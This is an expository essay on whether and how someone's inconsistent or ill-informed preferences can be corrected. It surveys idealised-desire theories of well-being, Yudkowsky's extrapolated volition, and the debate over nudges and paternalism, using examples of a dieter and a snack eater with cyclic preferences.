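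His example is Lonnie, who feels ill while travelling abroad and craves milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, and that clear fluids would soon help, though Lonnie would find them distasteful. So Lonnie-Plus might want Lonnie to want clear fluids, or at least to act as if he did.

On this account, the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and situation, and Lonnie-Plus wants him to drink them because of those facts. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. A perfectly informed physicist would give a particular event a probability of one fifth because the laws of physics make it that likely, and her opinion does not make it so.

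Asking for advice matters in the dieter's case because her adviser doesn't share her weaknesses. An adviser with perfect self-control might keep a box of chocolates on her own desk but want the dieter to keep none. She might also recommend one bar a week, knowing that a total ban would make the dieter miserable.

Railton thinks people often learn what is good for them without an adviser. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Later he happens to buy some 7-Up and feels better, and over several trips he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill, perhaps without knowing why. It is harder to learn about candy this way, because the pleasure is immediate and the harm builds up over months. Railton says such learning is less reliable when the link between an act and its results is less direct. He also points out that people keep eating more sugar even in societies that recognise it as a health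 hazard.

Railton expects the adviser's views to rank the snack eater's options. He allows that several may tie for best, but a cycle isn't a tie. An adviser who imagined herself in the snack eater's place, with the same tastes, might find that she had the same cycle. If faultless reasoning rules this out, she must have dropped at least one of the three preferences, and Railton's account doesn't imply that she could work out which to drop by learning more about the snacks.

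### Extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that an extremely powerful artificial intelligence should try to do what humanity as a whole would want under certain improvements, where people's improved wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives a later version of this proposal. Yudkowsky starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that it holds the diamond. The diamond is actually in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

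Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what she would want if she knew more, thought faster, were more the person she wishes she were, and had developed further in the company of other people. The third change goes beyond Railton's. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but says it is because Steve is a danger to others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by his decision, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The same reasoning could apply to a dieter who wishes she didn't crave candy, although her wish deserves less weight if it only reflects what her friends think.

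Yudkowsky describes three ways in which an extrapolation can go wrong. He admits that these measures are provisional.

| Measure | What it means | The dieter | The snack eater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | Nobody can predict what the improved person would want | She'd want candy only if she missed lunch, and nobody knows whether she will | With more thought, she could settle on any of several rankings |
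| Muddle | The person contradicts herself, or would object whatever she got | If she eats the candy she regrets it, and if she doesn't she feels deprived | Whichever snack she gets, she prefers another |
| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the result to the actual person | Short, if she agrees as soon as she sees the calorie count | Long, if her improved self has tastes she can't understand |

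When spread and muddle are high, Yudkowsky wants the machine to leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess. He also thinks distance should weigh more heavily against encouraging something than against preventing harm. He imagines that people's far wiser future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. That might not justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably would justify stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

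These measures don't make the snack eater's preferences more consistent, but they give an observer a way to report that extrapolation has failed. Harsanyi's definition provides no way to do this, and Railton's covers only the case where several options are equally good.

### What more facts can settle

Information can settle the dieter's conflict because the conflict depends partly on how much a candy bar would harm her weight, and she could be wrong about that. In the earlier example, the bar gave her 5 units of pleasure, and each unit of harm mattered between half as much and as much as a unit of pleasure. Let h be the harm and w its importance, so that the bar is worth 5 − wh. If h is less than 5, the bar is worth eating for every w between 0.5 and 1. If h is more than 10, it is worth refusing for every such w. So if she thought the harm was 7 and a doctor convinced her that it was 3,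 she would know what to do without deciding exactly how much her weight matters. If the doctor confirmed that it was 7, she still wouldn't know what to do.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a gap in a person's preference ranking that she can fill in only one way is most likely there because she hasn't learned or thought enough. If she could fill it in several ways, the outcome is undetermined until she fills it.

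The snack eater may have nothing left to learn about her snacks. She has eaten all of them many times and knows their calorie counts. If the scores behind her preferences are correct, a complete description of each snack will only confirm them. She might still learn something about herself, for example that popcorn always leaves her hungry an hour later and that this bothers her more than she had realised. An adviser who fully understood her psychology would notice that. But there may be no such fact, and then Thoma's argument against purification applies to the adviser as well, because the snack eater's desires would support several rankings equally well even if she knew everything.

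### One adviser and every possible life

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel argues that full-information accounts are unworkable. The adviser is supposed to know what each of a person's possible lives would be like. Some of that knowledge may come only from experience, so she might have to live those lives to judge them. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of Sobel's paper on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes two ways she could do this.

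A better-informed self could live each possible life in turn and remember them all. But her memories of earlier lives would prevent her from experiencing the next one as someone who had known only that life would. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a first kiss, which nobody can have twice. Alternatively, she could forget each life before starting the next. She would then judge every life from the inside, but her judgements might conflict, and she would need some further way to decide between them.

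Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raises a similar difficulty about choices that change who a person is, such as the choice between a religious life and a secular one. According to Norlin's (1995) review, Rosati contrasts these with a choice between liquorice and peach ice cream. Your tastes don't depend on which flavour you eat, but a life of close attention to other people's feelings gives you different tastes from a life of determined insensitivity. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference.

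Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, and that her arguments don't apply to accounts in which the adviser knows as much as the person is capable of knowing. *Against utilitarianism* quotes Mark Murphy's similar suggestion that requiring less information might avoid both Sobel's and Rosati's objections. The summary also describes a 2006 thesis by Stephen Campbell in which the adviser compares lives two at a time and uses a points system to deal with ties and cycles. Like the friend's methods for ranking the snacks, the points system relies on a principle that the person may not share.

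The objection is strongest when the choice is between whole lives. Someone can try a hot dog, chocolate and popcorn in one afternoon and remain much the same person. But if the dieter is choosing between decades of watching what she eats and decades of not caring, she would learn to enjoy different things in each life. In 2009, Sobel himself still regarded informed-desire accounts as the most plausible available.

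### The order in which she learns

Railton admits that his account may not give definite answers. He suggests reaching A+ through a series of small changes in belief, since we often know how a small change would affect someone. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, for example, he would no longer want to act on his craving. But this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the final result, which Railton calls "a big 'if'".

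Even with the same facts, the snack eater could end up with different preferences depending on the order in which she reviews them. This could happen if she considers one pair at a time, confirms each preference unless it conflicts with those she has already confirmed, and never revisits a decision.

| Pairs she reviews first | Ranking she ends up with | Preference she drops |
|---|---|---|
| Hot dog and chocolate, chocolate and popcorn | Hot dog, chocolate, popcorn | Popcorn over hot dog |
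| Chocolate and popcorn, popcorn and hot dog | Chocolate, popcorn, hot dog | Hot dog over chocolate |
| Popcorn and hot dog, hot dog and chocolate | Popcorn, hot dog, chocolate | Chocolate over popcorn |

She always drops the preference she considers last. A better reasoner would notice this and distrust the result, but she would then need another way to choose which preference to drop, or she would have to keep her cycle.

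Vividness raises a similar problem. A table of calories, a film about heart disease and a photograph of herself ten years ago could each give the dieter accurate information about candy but might leave her wanting different things. Brandt asks for the most vivid presentation, but several may be equally vivid. Railton also concedes that giving someone the knowledge to judge her interests may change the psychology we were trying to learn about, but he replies that asking people about their ordinary preferences can change those too, and that this is a reason for caution rather than giving up.

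His second argument for definite answers is that people's desires tend to become more alike as their beliefs do, so specifying everything an adviser believes might determine most of what she wants. He calls this empirical claim another big "if". *On the limits of idealized values* is less hopeful, arguing that without strong empirical assumptions, idealisation is poorly suited to providing a single authoritative standard of value.

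A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* suggests accepting some indeterminacy, so that neither of two lives is better for a person if her well-informed selves disagree about which to recommend. That matches the test of a faithful reconstruction, and it would leave the snack eater's three snacks unranked.

### Why listen to the adviser?

Rosati also argues that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and that her adviser may care about other things. For example, a blunt woman's adviser has to feel what her friends feel to understand how she hurts them. The woman herself may lack that empathy, and so have no interest in what an empathetic adviser would want for her. Similarly, Norlin says that someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her wants her to.

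*Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* identifies the intuition behind this objection. If we use desires to judge how well someone's life goes, the goals we consider must not be completely alien to her own.

Heathwood discusses an example from James Griffin, who has never acquired a taste for caviar. A fully informed Griffin might love it, but serving it to the actual Griffin would not benefit him. Railton's version avoids this mistake because the adviser says what she would want for her actual self, with her unrefined palate. But the adviser might despise her ignorant former self and wish her ill. If we stipulate that the adviser wants only what is good for that self, the account becomes circular, since it was supposed to explain what being good for her means.

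Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, considers a Harvard professor who has a job offer from Los Angeles. Brandt advises him to ask whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy, and expects the answer to settle what he should choose. The answer can settle this only if the professor has some reason to care about the outcome of a treatment he will never undergo.

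A better-informed self is often a good guide to what suits a person. Sobel points out that people in an unfamiliar town ask the locals where to eat, and that it would be strange to avoid asking for fear of acquiring alien desires. If someone would like butter pecan ice cream once she tried it, the flavour suits her, even though she doesn't want it yet. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to Rosati that the motivations the better-informed self starts from include the person's ideals about what kind of person to be.

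Sobel's examples work because the person would recognise the adviser's reasons as her own. In Yudkowsky's terms, the distance between her and the adviser is short. A dieter who learns that her "sugar-free" candy is full of sugar will thank whoever told her. But if studying nutrition had made her adviser indifferent to the taste of food, the dieter could reasonably question whether the adviser's preferences were relevant to her.

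### Enoch's watch

The philosopher David Enoch asked a more basic question in *Why Idealize?* (2005). A subjectivist about well-being thinks that something is good for a person because she desires it. Why, then, should the subjectivist consult desires the person doesn't have?

Enoch compares idealisation to checking a watch's battery. We check it because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a working watch is more likely to show the time correctly. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and we would have no reason to check. In the same way, improving someone's knowledge before asking what she wants makes sense if her desires are evidence of a good that exists independently of them. Subjectivists deny that such a good exists. Enoch concludes that most of them idealise only because actual desires give implausible results, which makes idealising ad hoc. He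 is less critical of those who openly offer a revised concept of value in place of the ordinary one.

Sobel answers that there is an independent fact to get right, namely what each option would really be like, but that this isn't a fact about value. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester would have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she was equally hungry each time, and vary the order. These precautions help her taste what is actually in front of her, and the tester needn't assume that some flavour is the right one to like. Similarly, someone who wants an option only because she misunderstands it doesn't, in Sobel's sense, want the option as it really is.

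Enoch was not persuaded, and responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel's reason for idealising seems a good one, but it justifies only part of the idealising that Harsanyi and Yudkowsky do. It supports telling the dieter what the candy will taste like and how she will feel afterwards, but not replacing her with someone calmer or better behaved, unless she misjudges the candy when she is hungry. Nor does it support making the snack eater consistent. She can know exactly what all three snacks will be like and still prefer them in a circle, and each preference will then be for the snack as it really is.

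### Doing without the ideal self

Some philosophers think a person's well-being depends on their actual desires, not on what they would want if they were better informed. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, and Heathwood both defend theories of this kind. The obvious objection is that actual desires can be badly informed. In Heathwood's example, a man longs for a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Eating it would be bad for him, although he wants it.

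Heathwood replies that eating the pie is good in itself for the man but bad for him overall, because it will frustrate many of his other desires, such as the desires to avoid feeling sick and to go on a hike. By the same reasoning, the dieter's 5 units of pleasure are a real benefit, but eating the bar is bad for her overall if the 7 units of harm to her weight matter more to her. This reasoning has an advantage over Brandt's test because it doesn't depend on whether the facts would remove her craving, and many people who know exactly what is in a candy bar still want one.

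Fred wanted box A only as a means to the diamond, so an actual-desire theorist can say that getting the box does him no good. Heathwood gives the case of a skier who wants snow in the mountains and then has to cancel her trip. The usual solution is to count only what people want for its own sake. But Heathwood raises the difficult case of a father who is delighted by his son's top grades even though he may want them only for what they lead to. Enoch, as Sobel reports, asks why some actual desires should count and others not, and regards this as the same challenge that idealisers face.

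It can also be hard to tell what someone wants for its own sake. The dieter who says she wants to lose weight may want this for its own sake, for her health, or because she believes, wrongly, that her husband would be kinder. The natural way to find out is to ask whether she would still want to lose weight if she knew he wouldn't be kinder. That question is about what a better-informed self would want, but its only purpose here is to discover a desire she already has. Thoma thinks economists who correct only people's choice of means are on safer subjectivist ground than those who idealise for complete information, provided they identify the person's actual ends and the best means to them, which she too calls a big "if".

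Missing desires are harder to deal with than mistaken ones. Sobel imagines that he would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no wish to. An actual-desire theorist can answer that once he tasted it he would want more, and that this new desire would be satisfied. But the theorist is then counting desires that exist only if he gets the pineapple. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* shows that desires that depend on a choice can count against whichever option a person chooses. Its example is someone who knows that he will prefer to be single if he marries, and to be married if he stays single.

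Bykvist also warns of incoherence if desires determine what is good for a person while preferences determine what is better for her. He is concerned with preferences that depend on the option chosen, but the snack eater faces a similar problem even though her preferences stay the same. If we add up how far each snack satisfies her three desires, weighted equally, the snacks are all equally good for her, but according to her preferences no two are. Her desires and preferences are all actual and well informed, so a theorist who relies on them still has to decide which to follow.

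## Who may act on a corrected preference

A person may correctly rank someone else's preferences without having any right to enforce that ranking. A friend may be right that a dieter values losing weight more than candy, but if he takes a candy bar out of her hand, she can agree about her values and still tell him to give it back.

The doctor with an unconscious patient may have only a rough idea of what she values, but he has to choose between the drugs and the operation, and waiting is also a choice. He may have to act on a ranking that he couldn't defend as a faithful account of her preferences.

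### Who is correcting whom

When the dieter asks her colleague to leave candy off the tray, she gives him all the permission he needs. He doesn't have to know whether she is weak-willed or just finds temptation unpleasant. His decision is harder if she changes her mind on the day and asks for a bar. Ulysses foresaw this problem and told his crew to ignore his pleas. Unless the dieter gave a similar instruction, her colleague should probably hand over the candy.

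An adviser who shows the snack eater that her preferences form a circle needs less permission, because she can ignore him. But advisers can also influence what people want. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) describes Thomas, a patient who can't decide whether to have an operation. He agrees to it if his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing, but refuses if she stresses what he could lose by having it. Thomas makes the decision, but the doctor's emphasis determines what it is. She would leave more of it to him by describing both possible losses.

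The unconscious patient can neither ask for help nor refuse it. Her doctor may decide for her only because nobody else can, so his permission ends when she wakes up. If she then asks for the drugs, he can't insist on the operation on the grounds that her corrected survey answers favour it.

A planner, such as a cafeteria director or an official who requires warning labels on drinks, has the weakest claim to act on a corrected preference. The people she affects haven't asked for her help, can speak for themselves, and want different things. The director can at least argue that something has to go at the front of the counter, whereas the official could leave the bottles as they are.

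### "As judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein defend such planners in their 2008 book *Nudge*. They call their view libertarian paternalism because it favours steering people towards what is good for them while leaving them free to choose otherwise. Their test for a nudge is whether it makes people "better off, as judged by themselves".

Sunstein thinks the test is easy to apply when people already know what they want. Meredith, for example, wants to lose weight and is glad when restaurants start displaying calorie counts. He says the same of people who know they lack self-control, such as Joan, a student who wants to drink less and manages it after learning that most students drink little. Mary is a harder case, because she prefers whichever health plan she starts out in by default, whether it is cheap or expensive.

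Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, argued that Thaler and Sunstein use "as judged by themselves" in two senses, one of which is the judgement a person would make if she were free of error. In this sense the test covers many people, including Bill, who has eaten fatty food for years and sincerely thinks his diet is sensible. But if an official decides what Bill would think if he reasoned perfectly, the judgement is hardly Bill's own.

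At other times they mean a judgement that a person really holds but fails to act on. Thaler once noticed his dinner guests filling up on cashew nuts and took the bowl to the kitchen, and they thanked him. Sugden accepts that these guests wanted his help, but he doubts that such cases are common. He imagines asking Jane, an overweight customer who usually chooses cake, for her reasons. She could say that she can't resist it. She might also say that living to a great age doesn't appeal to her, that expert advice keeps changing, or that she doesn't believe in being obsessive about her resolutions. Some of these may be poor reasons, but only by giving the first would she admit to acting against her own judgement.

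Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, and 70 per cent agreed that they had some problem with self-control. Replying in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, Sugden (2017) points out that the survey asked about any such problem, large or small, and began by saying that many people believe they have one. He would rather count how many people use tools for restraining themselves. One British betting firm let its 2.7 million online customers lock their accounts for a fixed period, and about 3,000 accounts were locked each week. That is roughly one in 900, but the figure doesn't show how many of the other customers gambled more than they wanted to.

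Sunstein concedes that his test doesn't settle which of Mary's two health plans is better. It still rules out any plan she would dislike once she had it. He suggests choosing among the rest by studying people's welfare directly or by looking at what well-informed people pick for themselves. Sugden answers that even a person's satisfaction afterwards can depend on the setting. Thomas may be happy in the doctor's office with his decision to have an operation, then read a website that stresses the risks just before it and wish he had refused.

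### Means and ends

Sunstein compares a good nudge to a satellite navigation device, which picks the route but lets the driver choose the destination. He calls this paternalism about means, not ends. Sugden objects that a driver who uses such a device has hired an expert, which is no more paternalistic than hiring a gardener. The comparison fits the colleague whom the dieter asked for help better than it fits an official she has never met.

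Some corrections of means are hard to object to even when nobody asked for them. If the dieter wrongly thinks that a cereal bar has fewer calories than a chocolate bar, a label can correct her without changing what she wants. Another of Sunstein's examples is a forgetful heart patient whose doctor texts him reminders to take his pills. He wants to take them, so reminding him doesn't overrule anything he cares about.

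The distinction is harder to draw when a person also cares about the means. The dieter may prefer to lose weight by walking to work so that she can keep eating candy. In that case, someone who takes away her candy to help her lose weight is choosing more than the means. If she has never decided how much candy matters to her compared with her weight, an outsider who decides this for her is choosing part of her goal.

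Thoma warns that this leads to overcorrection, intervening when people aren't acting against their own interests. Even a mild intervention slightly interferes with someone's autonomy, so it needs some benefit to justify it. Thoma also notes that nudges usually target particular choices and rarely aim to make anyone consistent. If planners favour health for reasons of their own, she wants that decision to be under democratic control.

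### Protecting opportunities

Sugden would prefer economists to stop correcting preferences altogether. In a 2004 article and a 2018 book, *The Community of Advantage*, he proposed judging economic institutions by the opportunities they give people. Adding an option to a menu never reduces a person's opportunity, whether or not her preferences are consistent. By this criterion, a counter with all three snacks serves the snack eater better than one with only two, even though she has a best option only at the smaller counter.

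The dieter who wants an empty tray is a difficulty for Sugden's criterion because she is asking for fewer opportunities. A defender can answer that she gains an opportunity if she can choose in advance between a tray with candy and a tray without it. That is a good argument for offering people ways to bind themselves. But the chance to cancel her choice on the day would be a further opportunity, and if she has it, she isn't bound. The criterion doesn't explain why her earlier choice should limit her later one.

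The vendor who sells the snack eater three swaps is another difficulty for Sugden, because he only adds to her options. Sugden can reply that she got what she wanted each time, and that a person can regard all her choices as her own, including those she later reverses. If other vendors competed for her business, they would also undercut his fees. Even so, someone who looks only at her opportunities has no reason to warn her about him.

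### What planners don't know

Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman objected in a 2009 article, and again in their 2020 book *Escaping Paternalism*, that planners can't know enough to correct people's choices. A planner would have to find out what each person really prefers, how far her choices depart from it, what she already does to control herself, and how her biases affect one another.

Correcting one bias can make a person worse off if it was offsetting another. For the dieter with a β of 0.6, a candy bar brings 5 units of pleasure at once and 7 units of harm later. If she mistakenly thinks the harm is 9, the bar seems to be worth 5 − 0.6 × 9 = −0.4 on the day, so she refuses it. If she then learns from an accurate label that the harm is only 7, the bar seems to be worth 0.8, and she eats it. Assuming that her plan to avoid candy represents what she values, correcting her mistake has made her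 worse off.

Rizzo and Whitman add that planners have biases of their own, and that officials also have voters and lobbyists to please.

Ignorance is a poor reason for leaving things as they are, though. If officials do nothing, shops still decide what to put beside the till, and they profit from a craving whether or not the customer approves of it. Planners can also learn some of what they need to know by testing a nudge on a few people first. The objection is stronger against a ban or a tax, which customers can't opt out of, than against a reminder they can switch off.

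### Whether people want the nudges they get

Sunstein cites surveys in which large majorities in countries including the United States, Britain and Germany approve of nudges towards healthy living. Sugden accepts these results but suspects that many people want the nudges mainly for others. Asking people to pay for a nudge is a stricter test, because someone who wants it for herself should be willing to give something up.

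Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, measured how much households valued letters that compared their energy use with their neighbours'. They sent households a few letters, then had them make a series of choices between further letters and different sums of money, designed so that honest answers were in their interest. Households could show that they would pay to receive more letters or to stop them.

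The research centre J-PAL notes that people who run such programmes often just compare the value of the energy saved with the cost of the letters. This ignores the burdens on households, which might include the effort of saving energy or the discomfort of learning that the neighbours use less. When Allcott and Kessler counted these burdens, the letters still did more good than harm, but the usual method had overstated the benefit by a factor of 3.7. They put the possible overstatement at $620 million overall. They also estimated that choosing the recipients carefully would double the benefit, so the letters suit some households much better than others.

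It matters whose choices a nudge changes, as well as how much it changes them on average. Suppose half of a shop's customers overvalue a candy bar by $2 because they ignore its effect on their weight, and the other half value it correctly. The loss grows roughly with the square of the error, because a larger error leads to more mistaken purchases and a larger loss from each.

| Label | Error of inattentive customers | Error of careful customers | Average squared error |
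|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 | $0 | 2 |
| Lowers everyone's valuation by $1 | $1 | −$1 | 1 |
| Lowers only inattentive customers' valuation, by $2 | $0 | $0 | 0 |
| Lowers only careful customers' valuation, by $2 | $2 | −$2 | 4 |

Each label lowers the average valuation by $1, but the last one is worse than no label because it frightens people who were already choosing well.

In *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?*, Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2022) looked for this effect in an online experiment with 2,619 people. Participants first answered questions about nutrition and about whether they had sugary drinks more often than they should. Three days later, they chose between 12-packs of sugary and sugar-free drinks at various prices. They then chose again, and this time most saw one of three labels on the screen: enlarged nutrition facts, a written warning on a stop sign, or a warning with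 pictures. About a fifth received a pack they had chosen.

On average, the labels lowered what people would pay for a sugary pack by $0.43. Allcott and colleagues estimated that people overvalued each pack by $2.56 and that it cost other people another $1.22 in health care, so the labels corrected only about 11 per cent of the total. The effects varied widely, and people with more bias responded less. The warning with pictures had just over a third as large an effect on people who said they definitely drank too much as on everyone else, although the first group seem to have wanted help most.

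Allcott and colleagues put the overall benefit of the labels at 11 cents a pack if sugary drinks were untaxed. If the government already taxed them at the ideal rate, the labels would cause a net loss of 7 cents a pack, because the tax would have corrected the average error and the labels would mainly make errors vary more from person to person. Both figures depend on how the researchers measured bias, which assumed that an unbiased person knows as much about nutrition as a dietitian and doesn't think she has sugary drinks too often. Jane might reject that standard, since she could know less than a dietitian and still be content with her diet.

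The researchers also asked whether people would want the labels on a pack they received. On average, people said they would pay about $2 to have the nutrition facts and about $1 to avoid the picture warning. Those who didn't want a label most often said that it would make them feel bad, and many said they didn't need the government to tell them what to drink. The amounts were hypothetical, and the estimates of 11 and 7 cents leave them out. But if people really dislike the picture warnings even a quarter as much as they say, their dislike would outweigh an 11-cent benefit.

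### Candy and the food cycle

Helping the weak-willed dieter refuse candy doesn't give her a new aim, and she can say whether she wants the help. Her colleague may keep candy off the tray if she asks him to. If he moves it out of sight without asking, he takes a small risk of annoying her, as Thaler did with his guests, and he should put it back if she objects.

A cafeteria director has less freedom, even if she is sure about this dieter. Jane eats there too and may be content to eat cake. The director could display calorie counts, which both women can use or ignore, or let customers order lunch in advance. If she hides the cake from everyone, she needs a reason she can give Jane as well. She also can't use the dieter's settled judgement to justify restricting someone who sincerely changes her mind when the candy arrives.

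Mary approves of whichever health plan she has, but the snack eater will always prefer some other snack to the one she gets. The director therefore can't decide which snack to favour by asking whether the snack eater is better off by her own judgement.

The director could make the choice easier by removing a snack. The snack eater takes the hot dog if there is no popcorn, popcorn if there is no chocolate, and chocolate if there are no hot dogs. But then the director's choice of what to remove would determine what she eats. The director would also be overruling a preference that the snack eater affirms when she is calm and well informed, whereas the weak-willed dieter's own judgement is already against the candy.

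If the friend has to buy her a snack while she is out, he may buy any of the three, as long as he doesn't claim to have discovered her favourite.

The friend can also help her with the vendor. Warning her may not be enough, since she might pay the vendor even if she knew about all his offers in advance. But she still prefers more money to less, so the friend could offer to send the vendor away before the trading starts. If she accepts, she keeps her hot dog and her money, and the friend never has to decide which snack she likes best.
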